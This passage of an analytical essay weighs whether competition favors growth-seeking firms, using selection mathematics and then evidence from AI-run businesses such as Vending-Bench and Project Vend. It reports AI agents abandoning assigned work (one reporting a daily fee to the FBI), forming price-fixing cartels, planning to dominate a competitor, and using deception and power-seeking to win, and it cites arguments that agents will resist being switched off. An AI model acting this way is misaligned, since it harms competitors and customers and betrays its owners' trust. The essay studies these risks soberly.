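If the disposition also fades by 10% a year in every firm that has it, the second term is 0.505 × (−0.1) = −0.05. This is ten times as large as the selection effect, so average growth-seeking falls to about 0.45. When growth-seekers at full strength hold a share q of total size, selection adds about 0.02 × q × (1 − q) a year to the average, and fading at a rate f removes about f × q. The average therefore rises only if f is less than 0.02 × (1 − q). That limit is 1% a year when growth-seekers hold half of total size, and just under 2% when they are rare.

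Critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the soccer player Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition but replies that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal relationships that were hard to see. He also accepts that the equation cannot predict change over many generations without further assumptions.

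The criticism matters when the equation describes a small number of firms, because the covariance is calculated from actual outcomes, which combine luck with the effect of the trait. With ten firms of each type, the selection effect would be negative in about 41% of years despite the growth-seekers' real advantage, compared with about 1% of years with 1,000 of each. Rice's *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (2008) addressed this limitation by treating fitness as a range of possible outcomes with known probabilities. His equation shows that random variation in fitness amplifies the effects of selection.

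### Small advantages need many firms

If annual growth shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 0.20, a single firm with a growth advantage of 0.02 a year needs a century for that advantage to match one standard deviation of the accumulated shocks, since 0.02 × 100 = 0.20 × √100.

The growth-seekers as a group do much better. After 25 years their total size should be e^0.5, or 1.65, times that of the other firms, which gives them about 62% of the whole. Whether this happens depends on how many firms there are, because independent luck averages out within each group. With n firms of each type, where n is at least ten or so, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals after T years is approximately

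√[2 × (exp(0.04 × T) − 1) / n].

Here 0.04 is the yearly variance, and the 2 appears because both totals are uncertain. The expected advantage after 25 years is 0.5 in every row of the table below.

| Firms of each type | Noise in the log ratio after 25 years | Chance that growth-seekers have the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.6 | about 80% |
| 100 | 0.19 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | almost certain |

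A small advantage therefore has almost no effect on which of two rivals wins, but it can determine the makeup of a large economy. An industry with only a handful of firms is closer to the two-rival case.

A large number of firms does not help if the disposition to seek growth fades. A fade of 10% a year limits the total gain to 0.2, the same limit as when leaders leave at a rate of 10% a year. Firms that started as growth-seekers would end up with at most 55% of total size, and by then hardly any of them would still be seeking growth.

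Unlike a fade, however, a change of leadership need not lower the average level of growth-seeking. Suppose 5% of firms, by size, get new leaders each year. If the new leaders resemble the current mix of firms, weighted by size, then firms switch in both directions between growth-seeking and ordinary. The average does not fall, so selection can keep raising it. This could happen if large firms train most of the next generation of managers.

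The result is different if new leaders always come from an outside pool in which a quarter seek growth, roughly the proportion of American founders who wanted their business to be as large as possible. Each year's new leaders pull the growth-seekers' share back toward 25%, so selection raises it only to about 34%, where the two forces balance. New firms founded by people from the same pool would also pull the share toward 25%.

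### When a thousand firms are only twenty trials

The calculation above assumes that firms have independent luck. But growth-seekers may succeed and fail together, for example if they all borrow heavily and a credit crisis hits. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, shows how to account for this. If each carrier of a trait has outcomes with variance σ², and any two carriers have correlation ρ, the average outcome in a large group has variance ρσ². An average of 1/ρ independent carriers would have the same variance, so 1/ρ is the effective number of trials.

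At a correlation of 0.05, a thousand growth-seekers are equivalent to only about 20 independent trials, and so are a million. If the growth-seekers and the other firms each have shared shocks of this strength, but the two groups' shocks are unrelated, the noise in the log ratio after 25 years is about 0.32 instead of 0.06. The growth-seekers would still be ahead about 94% of the time, because their advantage grows in proportion to time, while shared noise grows with the square root of time. The advantage and the noise are equal after ten years. Organizations that run the same AI system might have unusually high correlations, since a flaw in the system could affect all of them.

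Shocks that hit both groups equally, such as a recession that cuts every firm's sales by the same percentage, cancel out of the ratio, so only shocks that affect growth-seekers differently from other firms can obscure the advantage.

Heavy tails reduce the effective number of trials in another way, by making each group's total depend on a few firms. Suppose every firm also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an opportunity that multiplies its size by 100. Over 25 years, each group of 1,000 firms would get two or three of these on average, but one group might get five and the other none. The noise in the log ratio would rise from 0.06 to roughly 0.25, about the level for groups of 50 or 60 firms without such opportunities. If the opportunities were rarer but a hundred times larger, a single one could determine which group dominated the economy.

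The same opportunities would help selection favor growth-seekers if growth-seekers were more likely to catch them. If they were twice as likely as other firms to do so, their expected total after 25 years would be about another 28% larger, though most would still never catch one. A study of typical firms would therefore miss this part of the advantage, and even a study of the totals could easily give the wrong answer if it covered only a few such opportunities.

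### Risk can hurt most growth-seekers but not the group

Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which of two actions maximizes profit when one has a higher average outcome but a wider spread, because a firm gets only one outcome from each action and cannot know it in advance. But one can ask which action would become more common under selection, and the answer depends on how correlated luck is among firms that choose the same action.

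Volatility slows a firm's growth because growth multiplies. A firm that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average proportional change of zero, yet it ends up 25% smaller. For modest growth rates,

mean log growth ≈ expected proportional growth − σ² / 2,

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The subtraction is the volatility cost. It is 0.02 a year at σ = 0.20 and 0.045 at σ = 0.30. At the same expected proportional growth, a firm that raises its volatility from 0.20 to 0.30 therefore loses 0.025 a year in mean log growth, which is more than the advantage of 0.02 in the example.

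Suppose growth-seekers have expected proportional growth 0.02 higher than other firms but a volatility of 0.30 instead of 0.20. Their mean log growth is 0.005 lower, and after 25 years the median growth-seeker is 12% smaller than the median other firm. Yet if there are many growth-seekers with independent luck, their share of total size rises to about 62%, because a minority grow large enough to more than offset the others' losses.

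Frank's result explains why the group escapes a cost that its typical member pays. Only the part of the variance that growth-seekers share, ρσ², counts against the group. When both types hold equal shares and have the same correlation ρ within each type but none between them, the growth-seekers have the long-run advantage if

0.02 > ρ × (0.30² − 0.20²) / 2 = 0.025 × ρ,

which holds as long as ρ is below 0.8. Above that, the growth-seekers rise and fall so closely together that there are too few independent winners to offset the losers.

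A trait's shared risk also hurts it more when the trait is common. When growth-seekers are rare, their good years barely change the average they must beat to gain share, but as they become common, their good years raise that average, so they gain less from good years than they lose in bad ones. Frank finds that this gives rare types an advantage on average. Both types may still not persist, because in a single market the fluctuations eventually leave one of them dominant.

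The policy that is best for a single firm can therefore differ from the one that spreads most. In one of Frank's examples, an organism can divide its effort between two ways of finding food, with average returns of 1.00 and 0.98. The returns are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 0.1. Using only the way with the higher average gives a long-run growth factor of 0.95, while a 60/40 split gives 0.966. An owner with one firm would likewise prefer to diversify. But if thousands of firms follow each policy with independent luck, those that always choose the higher average grow more in total, even though most of them would have done better by diversifying.

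Volatile firms are also more likely to close, as in gambler's ruin. The growth-seekers' 62% share assumes that no firm closes, so it overstates their gains if some run out of money before their growth recovers.

### Growth, survival and copying

Selection can act through growth, survival and copying, and these can work against each other. Suppose growth-seekers start with half of all firms and half of total size, and keep their growth advantage of 0.02 a year while they remain open, but 5% of them close each year compared with 3% of other firms, regardless of size. After 25 years without new firms, growth-seekers would make up only 37% of the firms still open but would hold just under half of total size.

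In reality, small firms close more often than large ones, so closures would remove less of the growth-seekers' total size than this. But they would still reduce the number of growth-seekers that other firms could learn from, and a company that fails after five years may leave little for imitators to study.

A policy can spread by copying before the firms that adopt it have grown, as it would if a hundred firms adopted a competitor's policy of opening a branch every year. In the Price equation for firms, this appears as a change within firms and not as selection, because the firms' shares have not changed. If the population were made up of routines instead of firms, each adoption would be a new copy and would be part of the selection effect. Researchers who use the equation therefore have to decide whether they are counting firms or routines before they can say how strong selection is.

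In several studies, selection among firms accounts for a relatively small share of the rise in average productivity, while changes inside firms account for much of the rest. Andersen and Holm suspect that this is partly because the studies count firms rather than individual routines. They also suggest that selection acts indirectly, because managers under competitive pressure change what their firms do. A small selection effect on growth-seeking would be similarly ambiguous, since firms might copy the disposition from successful rivals without those rivals gaining much market share.

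Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, applied the Price equation to about 14,000 online communities that play Minecraft, a building game. Each community runs on its own server, and its administrator installs small programs that enforce rules. The researchers recorded these rules and the number of active members from 2014 to 2016, weighting each community by its membership. They found positive selection for rules that strengthen the administrator's control and for rules that help administrators share information. But administrators tended to reduce the proportion of control rules within their own communities, so the equation's selection and within-community terms had opposite signs for those rules.

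Zhong and colleagues describe two ways in which selection could favor such rules: by helping communities last longer, or by leading other administrators to copy them. Their data do not separate the two, or show whether the rules attract members or a growing membership leads administrators to install more rules. The study also excludes about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, although selection through survival may be strongest early on. Still, it shows that researchers can measure both terms for thousands of organizations if they have repeated records of the trait itself. To do this for growth-seeking in companies, they would need to repeatedly ask managers about their aims or observe their choices.

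Selection can also favor a moderate level of a trait. Andersen and Holm distinguish directional selection, which moves the average, from stabilizing selection, which removes extremes. If firms that never expand lose customers and firms that expand recklessly go bankrupt, selection will favor moderate growth-seeking and reduce the variation around it.

### Copying lucky winners

Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful firms have in common, because uncertainty leaves them few other ways to decide what to do. Suppose imitators in the economy with equal volatility copy a firm chosen at random from last year's fastest-growing 1%. If shocks are normally distributed, about 57% of these firms are growth-seekers, compared with 50% of all firms. With Laplace shocks, the share is about 54%, because extreme growth is then weaker evidence of an advantage.

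Copying recent winners is mostly a response to luck, but it could still spread growth-seeking about as quickly as growth does. If a tenth of firms copied a recent winner each year, growth-seekers' share would rise in the first year by about 0.7 percentage points with normal shocks and 0.4 with Laplace shocks, compared with 0.5 from growth alone. Imitators do not need to understand why the winners won, as long as their errors do not favor firms that do not seek growth.

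A longer record makes growth-seekers easier to identify. With normal shocks, they would make up about 80% of the top 1% of firms by growth over 25 years. But long-lasting success can also arise by chance. Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, found that identical firms can develop lasting differences in profit if their resources or costs follow a random walk, in which each year's chance change adds to the last. One firm often stays ahead for a long time because losing an early lead takes an equally long run of bad luck. If two identical firms' sizes follow independent random walks, there is a 41% chance that one of them will be ahead at least 90% of the time.

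Alchian made the same point with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. He wrote that if they tossed once a second for eight hours a day, more than a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand years. The expected numbers are closer to 80 and 8, but this barely weakens the argument. Judging whether a century-old firm survived by luck requires knowing how many firms started out with it.

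Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, used data on US companies from 1965 to 2008 to build a benchmark for how often firms sustain good performance by chance. They ranked firms by performance and assumed that a firm's chance of moving from one percentile to another depends only on its current percentile, not on which firm it is or its past performance. Under this assumption, good performance can persist for a while even if there are no lasting differences between firms. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 firms are in the top fifth and each has a 60% chance of staying there another year, about 20 will be there for ten years in a row by chance, counting the first year.

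Henderson and colleagues found more sustained high performers than their benchmark predicts, so chance of this kind cannot explain all of them. But chance still produces enough false positives to mislead many observers. The team measured return on assets and the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, not growth. An article on the same project, Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, notes that every study of business success its writers had reviewed simply asserted what counts as great performance. A manager who reads those studies for policies to copy may be learning partly from lucky firms.

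Demanding a longer record, the usual remedy, can backfire. According to *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2012), when early success brings further advantages, a firm that has done well for a long time can be less likely to have superior capabilities than one that has done well for a shorter time. If investors give more money to last year's winners, for instance, an early lucky break can lead to decades of growth. A shorter record from a market where success brings no such help may be better evidence of ability. Rewarding recent winners also makes each group's total depend more on a few early events, which lowers the effective number of trials.

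Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, treat the search for superior firms as a problem of testing many firms at once. Their method shrinks each firm's estimated quality toward the average to allow for luck. The right amount of shrinkage can be large. In the example with normal shocks and equal volatility, we should expect a firm that grew 0.40 more than average last year to beat the average by only about 0.001 this year.

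Copying winners also favors volatility, which can matter more than the small advantage. In the earlier example, growth-seekers have a volatility of 0.30 and a mean log growth 0.005 a year lower than that of other firms. They would make up about 95% of last year's top 1% with normal shocks, and about 84% with Laplace shocks. Imitators would conclude that growth-seeking works very well, although a typical firm that adopts it will grow more slowly. Growth-seekers would also make up almost all of the bottom 1%, but firms looking for a policy to copy rarely study the worst performers.

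## Evidence from businesses run by AI systems

Some writers on AI risk argue that competition will favor AI systems that expand their own influence. The argument extends easily to AI-run organizations that pursue their own expansion, especially since people can copy an AI system more exactly than a founder's ambition. Researchers have begun to let AI systems run small businesses, which gives some direct evidence on whether competition favors such organizations.

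### Two arguments from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's three principles to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions with little supervision. He expects agents to vary because companies will give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it should earn more, and other companies should copy it. Developers can duplicate an agent exactly, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse earlier designs and data. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. He expects traits such as gaining resources and being hard to switch off to help them spread.

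This argument is about the spread of designs rather than organizations. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers shows the difference. Microsoft eventually built its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so the design spread to a rival company that remained independent. Similarly, an AI model that runs a thousand corner shops has spread widely even if none of the shops ever opens a second branch. Most American founders want to stay small, and they would presumably prefer an agent that respects this to one that keeps expanding the business. Hendrycks also lists usefulness to the user as a trait that helps an agent spread, and this trait could work against growth-seeking.

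In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe competition among firms that differ in how many decisions they leave to AI systems. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions. They also expect investors to prefer firms that can expand by buying computing power instead of training people for years. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asked. The argument depends less on accurate copying than Hendrycks's does, because every firm faces the same pressure and can adopt AI without imitating a particular rival.

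In this argument, the trait that spreads is delegation to AI. A firm whose AI managers pay out all its profit as dividends fits the argument as well as one that reinvests everything. To conclude that growth-seeking will spread, we would also have to assume that AI managers expand firms more readily than human managers do, or that owners who delegate more also demand more growth.

Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition his argument needs, though he calls such coordination unprecedented. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. This assumption matters because selection favors firms that delegate to AI systems only if those systems manage at least as well as people for the same money. If progress stopped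 before that point, the firms that delegated most would be at a disadvantage.

### The same business, five times over

The most useful evidence on luck comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested nine language models as managers of a simulated vending machine. Both authors work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Each model repeatedly chose what to do next, such as emailing a supplier, changing a price or waiting for the next day. It started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and went bankrupt if it could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. A formula with some random noise determined sales. The score was final net worth, which counted cash and unsold stock. Runs lasted at most 2,000 messages, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days.

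Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from the same starting point. Nobody can restart a real firm this way to see how it would have done with different luck.

| Manager | Average final net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
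| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

Sonnet had the highest average, but o3-mini made money more often. Two of Sonnet's five runs ended between $476 and $500, so the other three must have averaged about $3,370. All five runs used the same model and instructions, yet the best ended with at least seven times as much as the worst.

Five runs are far too few to detect a modest advantage when results vary this much. Sonnet's figures imply that the logarithm of final net worth had a standard deviation of about 1. With five runs of each model, researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one model's typical final net worth was about seven times the other's. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 in log net worth, they would need about 40,000 runs of each.

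Net worth also overstates how well the businesses did. In Sonnet's run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products instead of restocking the machine from storage, so unsold stock made up much of the growth. Across all runs by the two leading models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

Most failures began when an agent assumed on the morning of a delivery date that the goods had already arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock them. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet run declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. A Gemini run gave up with about half of its money left. Full memory doesn't seem to explain the failures, since many agents stopped selling long after their memory had filled up, and some stopped well before.

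These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones earn much more. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Futurism reports that, starting with $500, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

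An average of $8,000 could come from five runs that all ended near $8,000, or from one that reached $38,000 and four that never exceeded $500. The total for a large group of firms would grow equally fast in either case, but in the second case most of the firms would fail to grow, and a small group could easily include no fast-growing firm.

Higher scores do not yet show that AI-run firms have the competitive advantage Kulveit and colleagues expect. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents on a simulated network of vending machines where every restock requires a paid site visit. Four of the five did worse than a fixed inventory rule, so a firm using that rule would have outgrown most of the AI-run firms in that market.

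### Real shops, with people in the background

*Project Vend* (2025) gave AI agents a real shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the first phase, a single agent managed a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout for about a month. It was instructed to make profits and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

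The shop lost money. Anthropic recounts that an employee's joke request for a tungsten cube started a trend for metal cubes, and the agent offered prices without checking what the cubes cost. The agent's purchase of many cubes, which it then sold at a loss, caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. Even this tiny business had large, irregular opportunities, but the agent profited from neither of these.

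In the second phase, newer models managed the shop with better tools, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But customers had also started to tire of pressing for discounts, and Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it is impossible to tell from one shop how much each factor contributed. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals.

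Anthropic employees enjoyed tricking the agent, which makes them unusual customers. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that an agent running a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, whose instructions included making a profit, was soon manipulated too.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of more businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says it had installed seven machines by then, with more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine. The agents chose products, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco. An agent named Luna chooses its products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). NDTV's *Andon Market* adds that Luna started with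 a three-year lease, a budget of $100,000 and two human employees.

At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven. Such mistakes would cost the business more without the staff, so the café's results will partly reflect the staff's judgment.

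Each of these businesses is a single trial, so if the San Francisco shop prospers and the café closes, the difference might come from the agents, the neighborhoods, the staff or luck. Early reports of success are also weak evidence. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from 13 days after opening, mentions growing revenue, but almost any new shop's revenue can grow in its second week. The post also warns that novelty alone will not sustain a three-year lease.

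### Who wanted the growth?

An AI-run business that grows may only be following instructions. The agents in these trials were told to make money, and Vending-Bench scores them in money. This makes growth-seeking almost impossible to observe, because an agent that seeks growth would make the same choices as one that only follows instructions. An agent with one vending machine and no way to buy another also has little chance to show that it seeks growth.

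Project Vend came closer to explicit growth-seeking when Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to put more pressure on the shopkeeper. This agent set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and urged the shopkeeper to "build the empire." Its ambition came at least partly from Anthropic, which had given it the role and a tool for setting goals. It also enforced little discipline, approving requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

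People made the decisions that enlarged the business. Anthropic opened machines in New York and London because employees there felt left out, even though the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. AI-run shops have multiplied because people found the experiment interesting, not because the shops outcompeted others. This still counts as spreading by copying, but it would favor whatever traits make a shop a good experiment.

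Backlund and Petersson describe one clear case of an agent trying to expand without being told to. In a Sonnet run with poor sales, the agent blamed the machine's location, looked into permits for another spot, and arranged meetings about other locations and business models. Sales were actually poor because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine. It was trying to escape failure, and a human manager who misdiagnosed the problem the same way might well have done the same.

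In other runs, agents did less than they could have. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini five times the usual starting money, but it sold only slightly more items. When they removed the daily fee, sales did not rise, and the agent often waited for the next day. Nearly all of these older models became less active as the runs went on, though this could reflect poor ability to plan rather than contentment with a small business.

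Newer models have pursued money more aggressively, sometimes by means nobody requested. In a version of the test called Arena, agents run competing machines at the same location and can communicate. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 43% to 95%, but the result is probably not a fluke.

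In these runs, the agents used power over competitors to pursue an assigned goal. This would still harm the competitors, and it fits Hendrycks's expectation that agents with weaker limits have more ways to succeed. But a cartel often raises profit by selling less, so an agent that fixes prices is not necessarily seeking growth. The agents also sometimes break their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test lasting one simulated year, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

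### How copying and shared models alter selection

Exact copying should make a disposition last longer within one version of a model. This is an inference from how software works, since none of these trials tracked a disposition across copies. In the trials, copies behaved less alike than their identical parameters might suggest. One Sonnet run looked for new premises, another tried to close the business, and another steadily tracked sales and reordered its best sellers. Small differences early in a run seem to lead the same model to behave very differently later. A growth-seeking model might therefore produce many organizations that do not pursue growth.

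Developers can also change a disposition from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several earlier Claude models had used deception and sought power to win. It found no such behavior in Opus 4.8, although that model still formed some cartels. Much of the earlier behavior then returned in Fable 5. Two reversals in a short series of models are direct evidence that successors don't necessarily inherit every trait that matters. Selection needs only some resemblance between versions, as Hendrycks says, but that resemblance must include the trait being selected.

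Opus 4.8 also earned less than earlier models. This is consistent with a trade-off between behaving well and making money, although the versions differ in many other ways. Anthropic released it anyway, so success in simulated vending does not determine which model it releases next.

Frequent replacement can cancel out the benefit of exact copying. Suppose a growth-seeking model adds 0.02 a year to a firm's growth, the firm installs a new version every six months, and each new version keeps the disposition with a probability of 90%. Each version contributes 0.01, so the expected total is

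0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10.

The firm ends up about 11% larger than it would have been without the disposition. With a 99% chance of inheritance, the total would be 1.0, and the firm would end up 2.7 times as large. The result depends far more on whether each new model inherits the disposition than on how exactly people can copy a model between replacements.

Written instructions could outlast the models that follow them. An owner who tells an agent to reinvest all profits in new branches can give its successor the same instruction. Anthropic observed that better instructions changed how its agents treated discounts, so instructions can shape business decisions. We can only infer whether an instruction to expand has the same effect on successive models. If it does, the lasting source of growth-seeking would be the owner, as it can be in a firm run by people.

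Firms run by the same AI model could fail together. Anthropic observed that its AI chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper, which it attributes to both agents running on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In its account of the first phase, Anthropic also warns that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons across a larger part of the economy.

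However, firms that share a weakness do not necessarily fail at the same time. Suppose a thousand firms use a model with a flaw that bankrupts each of them with a probability of 5% a year. If each firm runs into the flaw separately, about 50 fail every year, give or take 7, and selection can act on a thousand nearly independent trials. If instead one event triggers the flaw everywhere, such as a trick that customers share online, no firm fails in most years, but about once every 20 years they all do. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second case selection has only a single trial to act on.

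Vending-Bench is evidence of the first kind of weakness. Different models misread delivery dates in the same way, though some runs of the same model failed while others did well. It is not evidence of the second kind of weakness, because Backlund and Petersson ran each simulated business separately. In a real economy, the businesses would be connected through suppliers, customers and news.

AI-run businesses might also make decisions faster. Hendrycks suggests that many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes. But selection through growth can act only after firms have grown at different rates, and firms can grow only as fast as customers buy. A Vending-Bench run compresses months of business into five to ten hours because its customers are simulated, whereas a month of sales at the real shop took a month. Speed could still matter where growth depends on quick responses, as in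 online advertising, but these trials did not test that.

Demand, capital and large contracts would presumably still reach AI-run firms irregularly. An AI-run firm could search for opportunities all day and in many places at once, which might help it catch more of them. But if thousands of firms searched with the same model, many would find the same opportunities, and at most a few could win each one. Growth rates would still have heavy tails, and better searching by everyone would not much change which firms had the largest jumps in growth.

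### Measurements that could test the claim

Neither Vending-Bench nor Project Vend measured the distribution or autocorrelation of growth rates, so their results cannot show whether AI-run firms grow as erratically as ordinary ones. A suitable simulation would let agents open and close branches and make expansion costly. Researchers would divide the agents at random into three groups, telling one to prefer expansion, another to keep the business small, and the third nothing about size. The third group would show how much agents seek growth without being told to, provided that their assigned goal did not itself reward expansion.

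Each combination of model and instructions would need many runs. If final log size had a standard deviation of 1, as in the Sonnet runs, an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.5 would take about 63 runs per combination, and an advantage of 0.1 would take about 1,600. Giving different agents the same sequence of simulated customers and supplier delays would reduce these numbers by removing some of the luck. The simulated businesses would also have to last several years, because a single year yields only one annual growth rate, and autocorrelation can't be calculated from that.

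To study real businesses, researchers would need monthly sales and employment data, including for businesses that close, and records of each change of model, instructions or owner. They would also need to know which decisions people made or reversed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. Records of which firms use the same model, and when each one fails, would show how often firms that share a model fail together.
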